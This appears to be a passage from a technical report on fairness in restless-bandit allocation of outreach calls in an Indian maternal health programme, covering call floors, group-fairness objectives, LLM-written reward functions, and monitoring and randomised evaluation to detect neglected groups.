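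Suppose the programme in the three-group example reserves two of its eight weekly calls for hard-to-reach women who are not listening. The numbers of engaged women, E in the responsive group and H in the hard-to-reach group, settle where

$$0.30E=4+0.40\times 6,\qquad 0.45H=1.5+0.15\times 2,$$

which gives E = 21.3 and H = 4.0.

| How the programme uses its eight calls | Responsive engaged (of 40) | Hard-to-reach engaged (of 30) | Self-correcting engaged (of 30) | Total |
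|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by index | 24.0 | 3.3 | 25.7 | 53.0 |
| Two reserved for the hard-to-reach | 21.3 | 4.0 | 25.7 | 51.0 |
| One call per 15 weeks for everyone, the rest by index | 18.7 | 4.0 | 26.0 | 48.7 |

Reserving two calls lowers the total by two women and raises the hard-to-reach group's count by two-thirds of a woman. The floor in the last row covers everyone and gives hard-to-reach women just as many calls. It lowers the total by more than twice as much, because two further calls a week go to self-correcting women. The real loss would be somewhat larger, since this result assumes that the programme can time each guaranteed call for a week when the woman isn't listening. A targeted floor lowers the total less, but the programme has to know in advance who belongs to the neglected group.

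The change is small for an individual woman. Over 72 weeks, a hard-to-reach woman would get about five calls and listen for 1.6 more weeks than she would without them. A responsive woman would lose 4.8 of her roughly 43 weeks of listening.

### Is equal access worth much if the call is weak?

Engagement among the hard-to-reach women rises from 11% to 13%, which supports the main objection to floors, that access to a weak intervention changes outcomes little. The programme could report that everyone now gets calls, even though seven in eight of these women still aren't listening. In Sharma and Meshram's scheduling simulations, a policy designed for fair outcomes was fairer between classes of users than one designed for fair inputs.

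Herlihy and colleagues give two other reasons for guaranteeing access. They cite evidence that many clinicians suffer mental anguish when scarcity forces them to deny a patient a helpful treatment outright, and that some resort to improvised care. If everyone has at least a small chance of a call, nobody has to be told she will never get one. They also argue that joining a programme is rational for a patient only if she can expect to do better by taking part, and a floor gives everyone that expectation. This second argument is weaker in mMitra, where every woman gets the recorded messages anyway.

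How much a programme must rely on the value of access to justify guaranteed calls depends on how it weighs outcomes. Unless it counts a hard-to-reach woman's engaged weeks about four times as heavily as a responsive woman's, it gives up engagement for access, and it should be able to explain why access is worth that loss.

A stronger reply is that the calls produce data. If 70% of hard-to-reach women would re-engage after a call, rather than the estimated 20%, the same two calls would raise the number of engaged women in the group from 3.3 to 6.2, and the total would be 53.3, slightly higher than without the floor. If the women respond alike, five weeks at two calls a week would usually be enough to tell which figure is right. If it is 70%, the programme could then move the group to the top of the list.

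A minimum probability is especially useful for decision-focused learning, which has to give extra weight to rare calls in past records. When every woman has at least a 5.6% chance of a call, no call needs a weight above 18, so the estimates for neglected groups become much steadier. For this to work, the programme has to record the probabilities it used.

Data from the guaranteed calls become less valuable once it is clear whether hard-to-reach women respond. If ten or twenty calls confirm that few do, the need to learn justifies only an occasional call to check whether that has changed. The rest of the guaranteed minimum has to be justified by the value of giving these women access to outreach.

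Both replies also depend on what counts as a call. All these methods count attempts, so a programme could meet its floor by ringing a woman when her husband has the phone. She would get no help, and her estimated uplift might fall. If the programme counted only conversations towards the floor and tried a different hour after each failed attempt, it would learn whether she doesn't benefit from calls or is just hard to reach.

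## What changes when the goal is fairer outcomes between groups?

A floor guarantees calls to a hard-to-reach woman, but she may still not listen to them. A programme can include narrowing the gap in listening between groups in its objective. Killian and colleagues call this approach equitable restless bandits. The planner divides people into groups, splits the weekly calls between the groups, and then calls the people with the highest Whittle indices in each group.

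### How the planner splits the calls

Let $V_g(b_g)$ be the total engagement that group g can expect over the programme if it gets $b_g$ calls a week. The planner solves

$$\max_{b}\ f\big(V_1(b_1),\dots,V_G(b_G)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_g b_g=K$$

where f turns the groups' results into one score. If f adds them up, this is the ordinary objective. Under maximin reward, the score is the average engagement of the worst-off group. Under maximum Nash welfare, it is the product of the group totals, so a very low total in one group pulls the score down however well the others do.

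The planner can find either split by assigning one call at a time. For maximin, she starts with no calls assigned, works out each group's average engagement, gives one call to the group with the lowest average, and repeats until the calls run out. For Nash welfare, she gives each call to the group whose total engagement it would raise by the largest percentage.

Computing $V_g$ exactly is as hard as the original problem, so Killian and colleagues use the value under the loosened budget, which is never lower than the true value. They prove that for a group of N similar people with b calls over H rounds, this overstates the true value by less than (N − b)H. With 100 people, 20 calls and 20 rounds, the error could still be nearly 1,600 on a total that cannot exceed 2,000. Because the bound is so loose, the evidence that the method works well comes from its simulations.

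### The three-group example under each goal

One weekly call to responsive women who are not listening raises the number engaged in that group by 1.33, or 10% of the 13.3 engaged without calls. One weekly call to the hard-to-reach group adds 0.33 engaged women to 3.3, also a 10% rise. For the self-correcting group, the rise is only 0.6%. Maximizing Nash welfare therefore means splitting the eight calls evenly between the responsive and hard-to-reach groups.

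Maximin gives all eight to the hard-to-reach, who are still the worst-off group afterwards.

| Goal | Calls to responsive | Calls to hard-to-reach | Responsive engaged | Hard-to-reach engaged | Total engaged of 100 | Gini index of group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total engagement (plain index policy) | 8 | 0 | 60% | 11.1% | 53.0 | 0.317 |
| Nash welfare | 4 | 4 | 47% | 15.6% | 49.0 | 0.316 |
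| Maximin | 0 | 8 | 33% | 20.0% | 45.0 | 0.315 |

Each call moved from the responsive group to the hard-to-reach group lowers the total by one woman, whichever goal is used. The goals differ only in how many calls are moved.

Killian and colleagues measure equality by the Gini index of the groups' average results, where 0 means that all groups do equally well. The last column shows that this index can barely change even when engagement in the worst-off group nearly doubles. In this example, moving the calls narrows the gap at the bottom, but it also widens the gap between the middle and top groups and lowers the average to which the index compares the gaps.

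### Why Nash welfare favours small groups

Suppose the 40 responsive women attend two clinics, 15 at one and 25 at the other, and the programme can make four calls a week to them. The women are alike, so a rule that treated them equally would give both clinics the same engagement rate. Nash welfare instead multiplies the numbers of engaged women at the two clinics, and this product is largest when the numbers are equal. Maximising it therefore assigns 3.25 of the four calls to the small clinic, where 62% of women are engaged, compared with 37% at the large one.

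Dividing each group's total by its size doesn't help, because that only divides the whole product by a constant. Killian and colleagues instead copy random members of the smaller groups in their model until all groups are the same size. They find the best split of calls, then scale each group's calls back in proportion to its real size. For the two clinics, this gives 1.5 and 2.5 calls, and 47% of the women at each are engaged.

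The correction relies on a conjecture that a group twice as large with twice as many calls produces about twice the engagement. This is exactly true in the long-run arithmetic of the three-group example, and Killian and colleagues found it well supported in their experiments. In that example, the correction changes the split substantially, from four and four to roughly six and two, which leaves 13% of the hard-to-reach women engaged and a total of 51.0.

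### What the simulations found

The maternal health simulation followed 200 women over 20 rounds, with 60 calls per round. Compared with the plain index policy, the two fairer policies (maximin and the corrected Nash) made the groups two to four times more equal on the Gini index, and total engagement fell by at most 15%.

The simulated setting was easier than mMitra's. The programme could call 30% of the women each round, while the health workers in the 2021 field study could call 3% a week. In each round, a simulated woman was "self-motivated", "persuadable" or a "lost cause", and a call made a difference only if she was persuadable. A lost cause had about a 40% chance each round of becoming persuadable again without any help. The three groups were also defined by how well their members responded to calls, which no programme knows when a woman enrols.

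Killian and colleagues created an artificial case where maximin goes wrong, with 100 people in five groups, A to E. Calls worked very well in groups A, B and C. In D and E, each person had a 40% chance of being engaged with or without a call. With 20 calls a round, maximin made the groups about 20 times more equal than the index policy did, and the corrected Nash policy made them about 10 times more equal, with almost no loss in the total.

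With 33 calls a round, maximin wasted many of them. By a rough calculation, about 17 calls a round are enough to bring A, B and C up to 40%. After that, D and E remain the worst-off groups however many calls they get, so maximin keeps assigning them calls that have no effect. Nash welfare avoids this because a call that changes nothing doesn't raise the product it maximizes.

Aiming for fairness reduced the total reward least in a simulated diabetes programme, with 300 patients in six groups defined by age and sex. When the reward counted blood sugar alone, or blood sugar and engagement equally, maximin made outcomes 1.5 to 2.5 times more equal with virtually no loss in the total. The planners could observe these groups, but Killian and colleagues had to assume how much patients of each age would benefit, so their assumptions partly determined how unequal the groups were.

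Separate budgets can also help when extra contacts have diminishing returns. Tang, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement*, worked with an American charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food. Under an earlier notification algorithm, volunteers completed almost 90% of downtown trips but only 40% of trips in some outer suburbs. The downtown region had 720 volunteers nearby, while the least popular region had 85.

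Tang and colleagues vary the number of notifications by each trip's region while keeping the average the same. They prove that using a fixed number for every trip can do arbitrarily worse than varying it, even on total reward. If notifying another downtown volunteer adds little, moving that notification to a suburb can both raise the total and narrow the gap. This isn't possible in the three-group example, because every extra call to lapsed responsive women adds the same 1.33.

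### How strongly should the worst-off count?

Total engagement, Nash welfare and maximin are three points on one scale, which *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) describes for bandit problems in general. Let $v_g$ be the share of group g that is engaged. The generalised mean is

$$M_p=\Big(\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}v_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

The power mean with exponent p is the ordinary average when p = 1. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking as the Nash product. As p falls towards −∞, it approaches the smallest share.

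In the three-group example, all eight calls go to the responsive women for any p above about 0.35, and to the hard-to-reach women for any p below about −1.15. A programme that chose p = 0.5 to show concern for the worst-off would therefore produce the same call list as before. A programme needs to test its choice of p on its own data before presenting it as a fairness policy.

A stricter goal can also be harder to learn. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) studies bandits whose arms don't change over time and measures fairness across successive rounds. For p below −1, its guarantee weakens exponentially as p falls unless the number of rounds exceeds $p^2k^{|p|/2}$, where k is the number of arms. With 20 arms and p = −4, that threshold is 6,400 rounds, or more than 120 years of weekly calls. The paper does not prove that every method needs this many rounds.

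In *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026) measure fairness across a fixed population, which is closer to the situation in a health programme. Their algorithm learns how much each person benefits and gives each a probability of getting the resource. The welfare function can be a generalised mean, a Kolm function, which responds to absolute gaps between people instead of ratios, or a Gini function, which weights people by their rank. The algorithm's average shortfall from the best possible welfare shrinks towards zero over time.

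However, their model assumes that a person's benefit never changes and that anyone who gets nothing has an outcome of zero. Neither is true of women who may listen without a call. If a planner entered the three groups' uplifts as the benefits, Nash welfare would give all 100 women the same chance of a call, however well they respond. Maximin would be worse, because it would equalise expected benefits by giving the most calls to the women who gain least from them. Half of the eight calls would go to the self-correcting group, which hardly needs them. To use this method for outreach, researchers would have to add to the model what happens to people who don't get a call.

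### Rewards that count very low adherence heavily

A planner can also favour the worst-off without defining any groups. In *Risk-Aware Interventions in Public Health*, which cut the number of simulated tuberculosis patients with very low adherence from 9.1 to 4.6 per 100, Mate and colleagues changed the reward for each patient. If b is the probability that she is taking her medicine, the standard reward is b. Theirs was

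$$\rho(b)=-e^{20(1-b)}$$

This curve is extremely concave, meaning that each further rise in b counts for much less than the one before. Raising a patient's probability from 0 to 10% counts about 22,000 times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. In practice this is close to applying maximin to individuals, so it reaches people whom a group average would hide. But it could also use many calls on a patient who barely responds.

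Mate and colleagues prove that an index exists under conditions that depend on how the steepest part of the reward curve compares with the flattest. The steepest part of this curve is about 485 million times as steep as the flattest, so the conditions would hold only if a patient's adherence today had almost no influence on her adherence tomorrow, whether or not she gets a call. The proof therefore doesn't cover realistic patients, and the evidence for this reward comes from the simulation.

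The method also depends on the health worker not knowing each patient's state. mMitra records whether each woman listened, so b is always 0 or 1, and any reward curve reduces to a constant plus a multiple of the state. That multiple is the same for everyone, so the order of the call list would not change. To change it, mMitra's reward would have to depend on a longer record, such as how many of the past ten weeks a woman had listened.

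### Matching the people called to the people enrolled

Singh, Tambe and Taneja (2024), in *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, add a penalty when the people selected for calls differ from the population as a whole. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a group makes up a share $s_g$ of those selected and $e_g$ of those enrolled, the standard formula is

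$$D=\sum_g s_g\log\frac{s_g}{e_g}$$

which is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they move apart. Initial results on maternal health data suggested that the penalty could improve fairness without making the solution worse.

This goal concerns who gets calls, so it is closer to a floor than to equal outcomes. It also penalises calling a disadvantaged group more than its target share. SAHELI selected women with no formal education at about twice their share of enrolment, which ARMMAN welcomed. The formula penalises this more than twice as heavily as selecting them at half their share. A programme that wants to favour a group would have to set a target share above the group's share of enrolment.

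### Fairness while the model is learning

All of these methods need estimates of how people respond, and decision-focused learning doesn't improve the estimates for a group that never gets calls. Verma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits*, made the split of calls between groups part of training. Once a group has its own share of the calls, choosing the wrong members to phone lowers the training score, so training favours better predictions of their behaviour.

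They report that this greatly improved equity on artificial and real public health data, with little loss in the total. But if the old records contain almost no calls to a group, they still provide little evidence for training on how a call affects that group's members.

### Rewards written from a planner's request

Changing a reward function normally requires a programmer. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, tested whether health staff could instead describe in words whom they wanted to favour and have a language model write the code. Google's Gemini Pro proposed reward functions, and a simulator calculated which groups would gain under each. Gemini then picked the one that seemed to fit the request best and used it as the starting point for another round.

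A simulation based on the records of 7,668 mothers tested 16 requests. Scores were scaled so that 0 matched calling people at random and 1 matched using a reward written by a human for that request. The language model's rewards scored 0.93 on average, compared with 0.57 for the ordinary reward, which counts every woman equally. ARMMAN did not use the system for real calls.

One request was to favour women who were "technically challenged". The human-written reward gave extra weight to women who relied on a husband's or relative's phone, who may well be hard to reach. The language model's first attempt also included women who could not read and women with an evening time slot. Its revised version covered only women who both used their husband's phone and had links to certain health organisations. A planner who checked only that the code mentioned phones could have missed how many women it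 left out.

How much extra weight a group gets matters as much as which group gets it. For a request to favour older women, the human-written reward counted an engaged week in the oldest group 21 times as much as one in any other group. In one example, the language model's final version counted it only 1.2 times as much. In the three-group example, hard-to-reach women have an index that is 3.6 times too low, so a weight of 1.2 would not change who gets calls, while a weight of 21 would give them all the calls.

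Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found in *Balancing Act* that when a request names two groups to favour, the language model sometimes chooses a reward that harms one of them. They therefore let the model write 20 candidate rewards but not make the final choice. A simulator scores each candidate on each part of the request, and a welfare function chosen by the planner, such as the sum, product or minimum, combines the scores.

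They tested this with 2,100 women and 210 calls a round, using real listening records but inventing the effects of calls. The total percentage gain in engagement for the favoured groups was 6.8 when the language model chose the reward and 13.1 when the separate step chose it. When the request also asked for as little change as possible for everyone else, the gain was −0.3 with the language model and 15.4 with the separate step. An added restriction should not increase the gain for the favoured groups, so the rise from 13.1 to 15.4 may be chance or may mean that the scores were an imperfect guide to the outcome.

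In *Balancing Act*, the welfare function balances the parts of a request, and the data describe women only by income, education and age. Hard-to-reach women would benefit only if someone included them in a request and the data could identify them.

### Who defines the groups?

The same women can look equally or unequally served depending on how the planner groups them. Suppose the 100 women in the three-group example live in two districts, each with 20 responsive, 15 hard-to-reach and 15 self-correcting women. If the planner defines groups by district, both maximin and Nash welfare give each district four calls. Within each district, the index then sends almost all of its calls to responsive women. Engagement is 53% in both districts, but still 11% among the hard-to-reach women.

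Grouping women by their response to calls would avoid this, but the programme would have to predict each woman's response from limited records. Grouping by income or education is easier, although income is a poor predictor of whether a woman has the phone when the programme calls. ARMMAN cannot group women in mMitra by caste or religion because it has no records of either for that programme.

Even in a well-chosen group, the average can hide the members who are worst off. If a few hard-to-reach women responded much better than the rest, the index would keep giving them the group's calls, and the average would rise without most members hearing from a health worker. A programme could set a floor within each group or split the group further, but estimates are less reliable for small groups.

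Eligibility filters also complicate group averages. If the programme excludes filtered-out women from the average, a group can look well served because its least reachable members aren't counted. If it counts them as not engaged, maximin may send more calls to the group, but those calls go to other members because the filter still blocks the women who lowered the average.

### When another kind of help is the better answer

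Maximin keeps sending calls to the worst-off group even when calls hardly help it. Groups D and E in the artificial case needed something other than a call, and the hard-to-reach women may too.

Suppose a home visit raised a hard-to-reach woman's chance of re-engaging from 5% to 50%, while a call raises it to 20%. One visit a week would add (0.50 − 0.05)/0.45 = 1.0 engaged woman in the long run, compared with 0.33 for a weekly call. Eight visits a week would raise engagement in the group from 11% to 38%, and the total number of engaged women would be 50.4. With eight calls a week under maximin, engagement in the group is 20% and the total is 45.0.

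Visits usually cost more than calls, but a visit like this would be the better way to help the group if it cost less than three calls. If it cost two, the programme could keep four calls for responsive women and replace the other four with two visits. About 18% of the hard-to-reach women would then be engaged, and the total would be 49.7. Both figures are better than those from the even split of calls under Nash welfare.

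The 50% is an assumption. The visits that Biswas and colleagues examined seemed to do little for women who heard almost none of the messages beforehand, though that comparison may understate the visits' effect. A programme could check this assumption by visiting a random sample of its hard-to-reach women and recording what had kept each from listening.

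## What monitoring would reveal a neglected group?

A programme's total can rise while a whole group gains nothing. In the three-group example, the index policy raises the number of engaged women from 42.4 to 53.0, but all the extra women are in the responsive group. Even if every hard-to-reach woman stopped listening, the total would be 49.7, well above its level without calls. Reporting only the average gain from a trial can also conceal neglect, because a small gain for everyone and a large gain for a few can produce the same average.

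*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) found this pattern in an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use a commercial search platform to choose candidates for employers. The audit examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant difference. But for mid-salary jobs, the agency shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men. People aged 55 and over did not appear in the data, though they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

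To find a neglected group, a programme has to break its figures down by group and count the people it never contacted. Five measures would cover most of this. ARMMAN and its research partners have tried parts of the approach, and the rest is a proposal.

| Measure | Formula | Denominator | How often | Blind spot | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Women filtered out, never selected, or selected but not reached ÷ women enrolled | Everyone who enrolled in the same month | Monthly | People who never enrolled | Counts published for the 2024 mMitra trial; routine use proposed |
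| Relative call share | Group's share of calls ÷ its share of enrolment | All calls; all women enrolled | Weekly | Whether the women answered or needed a call | Tried once in SAHELI |
| Engagement gain | Group's engagement in the programme − its engagement in an uncalled comparison group | All weeks of all members, called or not | Quarterly | Small groups | Tried in SAHELI by past listening; other groups proposed |
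| Uplift | Return rate after a random call − return rate without one | Non-listening women in a random draw | Every three to six months | Other kinds of help | Proposed |
| Prediction error | Average of (observed − predicted engagement) | Weeks with calls and weeks without, counted separately | Monthly | Calls to groups that get none | Tried in SAHELI for all women together, without calls; by group proposed |

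Income and education are the easiest ways to group women, but the programme should also group them by who owns the phone and by the cluster the model assigns them to. Grouping by cluster would directly reveal any cluster that never reaches the top of the list, whatever its members have in common.

### Counting everyone who enrolled

Monitors should track coverage among women who enrolled in the same month, because someone who joined last week has had little chance of a call. Dasgupta and colleagues published enough numbers from the 2024 trial to illustrate this breakdown. If the filter removed equal numbers from both arms, the women in the called arm divide roughly as follows.

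| What happened | Share of women registered |
|---|---|
| Filtered out as inactive | 42% |
| Eligible but never selected | 32% |
| Selected but did not answer | 6% |
| Spoke to a health worker | 20% |

A programme could produce this table for every group. Two groups with 20% in the last row might need different remedies if one loses most of its members at the filter and the other at the ranking.

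The counts need fixed definitions. The trial's participant table lists 4,495 women selected for calls, the text reports about 12,000 calls, and the weekly numbers add up to about 3,500. That total is close to the 3,469 women who answered, so "a call" may mean an attempt in one place and a conversation in another.

The programme also has to save the list of women it filters out, with the reason for each. In Barcelona, the platform returned only the profiles that matched a search and kept no record of the rest, so the agency could not check whether some groups were less likely to appear. For mMitra, health workers could also call a random hundred of the filtered-out numbers at several times of day to estimate the share of working phones to within about ten percentage points.

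### Comparing calls with enrolment

A group's share of calls gives the fastest warning. If 30% of enrolled women belong to a group and calls are proportional to enrolment, the chance that none of 16 calls goes to the group is $0.7^{16}$, or about 0.003. The programme in the three-group example makes 16 calls in two weeks, so if it had called no hard-to-reach woman by then, it could rule out chance as the reason. SAHELI makes 1,000 calls a week, so one week without a call to a group would be equally strong evidence even if the group made up only 0.6% of enrolment.

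A low share is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove neglect. The self-correcting women also get no calls, and 86% of them are listening. American employment guidelines treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign, and Galdón-Clavell uses that ratio as a benchmark, not a legal test. An index policy will often fall below 80% by design, but a phone programme could still use the threshold to decide which groups need the slower checks.

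Moon and Guha (2026) point out in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that the ratio between the shares of two groups that get a resource can give the opposite impression from the difference between those shares. Suppose a programme serves 1,000 urban and 1,000 rural women, and its top-ranked cluster contains 100 of the urban women and 10 of the rural ones. All the other women are tied below them.

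| Calls available | Urban women called | Rural women called | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,055 | 55% | 50.5% | 4.5 points | 1.1 |
| 55 | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 points | 10 |

The difference is the same in both rows, but with 55 calls an urban woman is ten times as likely to get one. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking this ratio can grow without limit as resources shrink. A programme that reports only the difference could therefore miss the effect of a budget cut.

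*The Accuracy Trap* (2026), which studies public welfare systems, proposes that agencies report the ratio for a range of plausible budgets. An index programme can do this without phoning anyone, because it already has the ranking and only needs to move the cut-off. In the three-group example, this would show that hard-to-reach women are called regularly only when the budget exceeds about 11 calls a week. *The Accuracy Trap* also suggests putting people into broad priority bands and drawing lots within each, which would reduce the ratio but ignore small differences in score.

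### Comparing engagement with an uncalled group

A group's engagement can fall because its members lose interest over time, or rise because a network outage has ended. To separate these changes from the effect of calls, the programme needs a randomly chosen holdout group that gets no calls. While calls are scarce, a small holdout need not lower the total number of calls, because health workers can call other women instead. But women in the holdout lose their chance of a call, so the programme should limit how long the holdout lasts and get ethical approval, as the SAHELI researchers did.

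SAHELI's comparison had 5,000 women in each arm. Women with no formal education were 2.8% of enrolment, so each arm would have had about 140 of them. If around half were engaged, a sample that small could reliably detect only a difference of about 17 percentage points or more. If a fifth of these women got a call and each call raised engagement by 30 points, their average engagement would rise by only six points. The programme would have to combine many months of data to detect that.

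The effect of a floor is even harder to detect. Reserving two weekly calls for the hard-to-reach women in the three-group example raises their engagement from 11.1% to 13.3%. A trial would need about 3,400 such women in each arm to detect that increase reliably.

Prediction errors show up sooner. If the model predicts that 10% of a group's non-listening women will return each week without a call, and the true figure is 5%, about 240 weekly observations are enough to detect the error. The three-group programme would collect that many from its hard-to-reach women in nine weeks. The programme should average the signed errors, so that random errors largely cancel and a consistent error in one direction remains. However, accurate predictions of what women do without calls do not show whether the model accurately predicts what they do when called.

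### Reserving some calls for a random draw

The only direct way to learn whether calls would help a passed-over group is to call some of its members at random. Let $p_0$ be the chance that a woman returns without a call and $p_1$ the chance with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of women needed in each arm is roughly

$$n=\frac{7.85\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

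If a call raises the return rate from 5% to 20%, n is 73. If it raises the rate only to 10%, n is 432, about six times as large. Cutting the gap to a third would by itself multiply n by nine, but the increase is smaller because individual outcomes vary less at a return rate of 10% than at 20%.

Suppose a programme makes 1,000 calls a week and reserves 5% of them, or 50, for people chosen at random, split equally among ten groups. Each group then gets five random calls a week. The table compares this with the three-group programme if it made two random calls a week to its hard-to-reach women.

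| What the programme wants to detect | Data needed | Three-group programme | 1,000 calls a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group with 30% of the women gets no calls | 16 calls | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Women return without a call 5% of the time instead of the predicted 10% | 240 weekly observations | 9 weeks | 1 week |
| A call raises the return rate from 5% to 20% | 73 women per arm | 37 weeks | 15 weeks |
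| A call raises the return rate from 5% to 10% | 432 women per arm | 216 weeks | 86 weeks |

The figure in the last row exceeds the length of the mMitra course that *Efficient Public Health Intervention Planning* reports, so the women who provided the data would have left before the programme had an answer. About ten calls are usually enough to find a large underestimate, such as an estimated return rate of 20% when the true rate is 70%.

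In the 2024 trial, 77% of the women selected for a call answered. If the 20% return rate applies only to women who answer, and the rest behave as if nobody had called, the programme needs about 109 women per arm instead of 73. It should still count unanswered calls, because women who answer may differ from those who don't.

The programme also needs fewer random calls because most women in a low-ranking group are not called anyway, which leaves far more uncalled women than it needs for comparison. If it knows their 5% return rate precisely, about 33 random calls are enough to detect a rise to 20%. At five calls a week, that takes seven weeks.

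If calls had no effect in any of the ten groups, testing each at the 5% level would still produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group has to meet a 0.5% threshold. This raises the sample for the larger effect from 73 to 123 women per arm and the wait from 15 weeks to 25. Checking every week makes the problem worse. Testing ten groups on each week's new data for a year means 520 tests, and about 26 would give false alarms at the 5% level. The programme should decide in advance when it will test, or use a sequential method that allows for repeated testing.

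In the three-group example, random calls achieve about a third of the benefit of index calls, so reserving 5% of calls for random selection would give up only about 3% of the programme's total gain. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) also defends lotteries on moral grounds, because they respect the claim of everyone who could use the resource by giving each person a chance.

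### Learning while still favouring some people

An equal draw isn't the only option. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, choose each person's probability of getting help, p, so as to minimise the average of

$$\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{1-p}$$

while staying within the budget and keeping a set level of priority for people in need. This sum reflects the uncertainty in the estimated effect. It is 4 when p is 50% and about 101 when p is 1%, so estimates become very imprecise when almost nobody of a certain kind gets help.

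The method was tested on records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, of 9,213 people eligible for housing help and 76,052 released from jail, using simulated treatment effects. It often kept 90% of the value of targeting the neediest while needing less than twice the sample of an ordinary randomised trial. That result is for estimating the average effect over everyone. For a neglected group, the programme would use a version that minimises uncertainty for that group only, and could measure priority by the Whittle index instead of need.

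Many public services have waiting lists that make a direct lottery awkward. In *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026) instead randomise which priority queue a person joins, giving people at higher risk a better chance of joining the top queue. Staff serve the queues in order of priority, and people within each queue in order of arrival. Comparing treated and untreated people with the same characteristics gives the average effect of treatment, provided that arrival times are unrelated to how people would fare and that people of every kind have some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated.

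If people tend to arrive when times are bad, that comparison is misleading. The random queue assignment still gives an estimate, but only for people whose queue decided whether they got help. If some women always go to the bottom queue and the budget never reaches it, the design provides no evidence about them.

### Evaluating an index policy

A trial of an index policy usually has one arm in which the highest-ranked women get calls and another in which nobody does. The early mMitra trials compared whole arms. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* that this can hide the effect on the few women who got calls. Most women in the first arm get no call, so on average they do no better than their counterparts in the second, but random variation in their outcomes still adds noise to the comparison.

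Whether one woman gets a call depends on how the others rank, so the women's results are not independent, although standard tests assume they are.

Boehmer and colleagues instead run the index policy on both arms and compare the two lists. If R is the number of weeks a woman is engaged and k the number of women on each list, the two estimates of the effect per call are

$$\text{whole arms: }\ \frac1k\Big(\sum_{\text{arm with calls}}R_i-\sum_{\text{arm without}}R_i\Big)$$

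$$\text{lists: }\ \frac1k\Big(\sum_{\text{called}}R_i-\sum_{\text{would have been called}}R_i\Big)$$

Both estimates have the same expected value, but the second leaves out people the policy would not have called. Boehmer and colleagues also proved that valid confidence intervals exist for both in large trials with a single round of calls. In a simulation based on mMitra, with 5,000 women per arm and a fifth of them called, the margin of error was 0.67 engaged weeks per call for the whole-arm estimate and 0.22 for the second. When calls were very scarce, the whole-arm margin could be eight times as wide as the second estimate's.

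They then reanalysed the trial of two Whittle lists, in which each arm had 3,000 women and 1,800 calls. Over ten weeks, they could not establish with either method that calls from the list trained for accurate predictions had a positive average effect. For the decision-focused list, the lower end of the 95% interval was around zero. Among women called early in the trial, the decision-focused list had a significant positive effect, and so did the other list after they adjusted for the women's characteristics. Following the women for 25 weeks instead of ten strengthened some results, which suggests that the effect of a call lasts.

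The method gains precision by excluding the women who matter most when checking for neglect. In the three-group example, both lists would contain only responsive women, so the method would accurately measure how much a call helps them but provide no evidence about hard-to-reach women.

Boehmer and colleagues' comparison also works in a standard trial where everyone in one arm gets a call. Researchers can choose the ranking afterwards and estimate the effect of calling the women at the top. With the same data, they could compare the bottom fifth of each arm to estimate how calls affect the women the policy would pass over. A programme could not call everyone, but it could run such a trial with a few hundred women.

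Another approach needs no extra calls. Women just above the cut-off resemble those just below it, so a difference in their later engagement is probably due to the calls. Where many women share an index, as in SAHELI's clusters, the system in effect chooses at random among those tied at the cut-off. If the programme records who was in the tie, it can treat each week's choice as a small randomised trial. But either comparison measures the effect only near the cut-off, and a group at the bottom of the list may be far from that point.

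### What a single check of the call list would miss

SAHELI's one-off check of education and income could not reveal unanswered calls or women passed over within a group. Such a check also misses people outside the enrolment records, and any group that gets its proportional share of calls even though the model underestimates its uplift. A group's share is the same whether a hundred calls go to a hundred women or to the same five, so the programme should also count how many different women it has called. The one-call limit in the 2024 trial removes this problem of repeat calls.

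A check can also go out of date. In Barcelona, the gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, although the agency had documented no deliberate change to the system. Galdón-Clavell writes that an audit at one point in time gives "a snapshot of a moving target". Part of the narrowing may only reflect lower shortlisting rates for everyone, which fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period. Halving everyone's chances would by itself have cut the gap to about 3.2 points.

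The mix of people who get calls from a phone programme could change within a week if a new batch of people enrols, the filter changes or the model is updated. Each group's share of calls therefore needs a weekly check, while the slower measures can wait until there is enough data.

### Unrecorded traits and overlapping groups

Missing data can hide a group even when the form asks the right question. In the Barcelona records, 24% of entries had no gender and 14.5% had no country of origin. If people who leave a question blank are less likely to be selected, excluding them makes the results look better than they are. A programme should treat "not recorded" as a separate group.

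Caste and religion are harder to monitor because mMitra deliberately doesn't record them. As Verma and colleagues noted in 2022, the responsible-AI principles of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, prohibit discrimination on either basis. An independent organisation could check for such discrimination without adding caste or religion to the programme's database. It would interview a random sample of enrolled women, with their consent, match their answers to the call records using code numbers, and give the programme only the totals.

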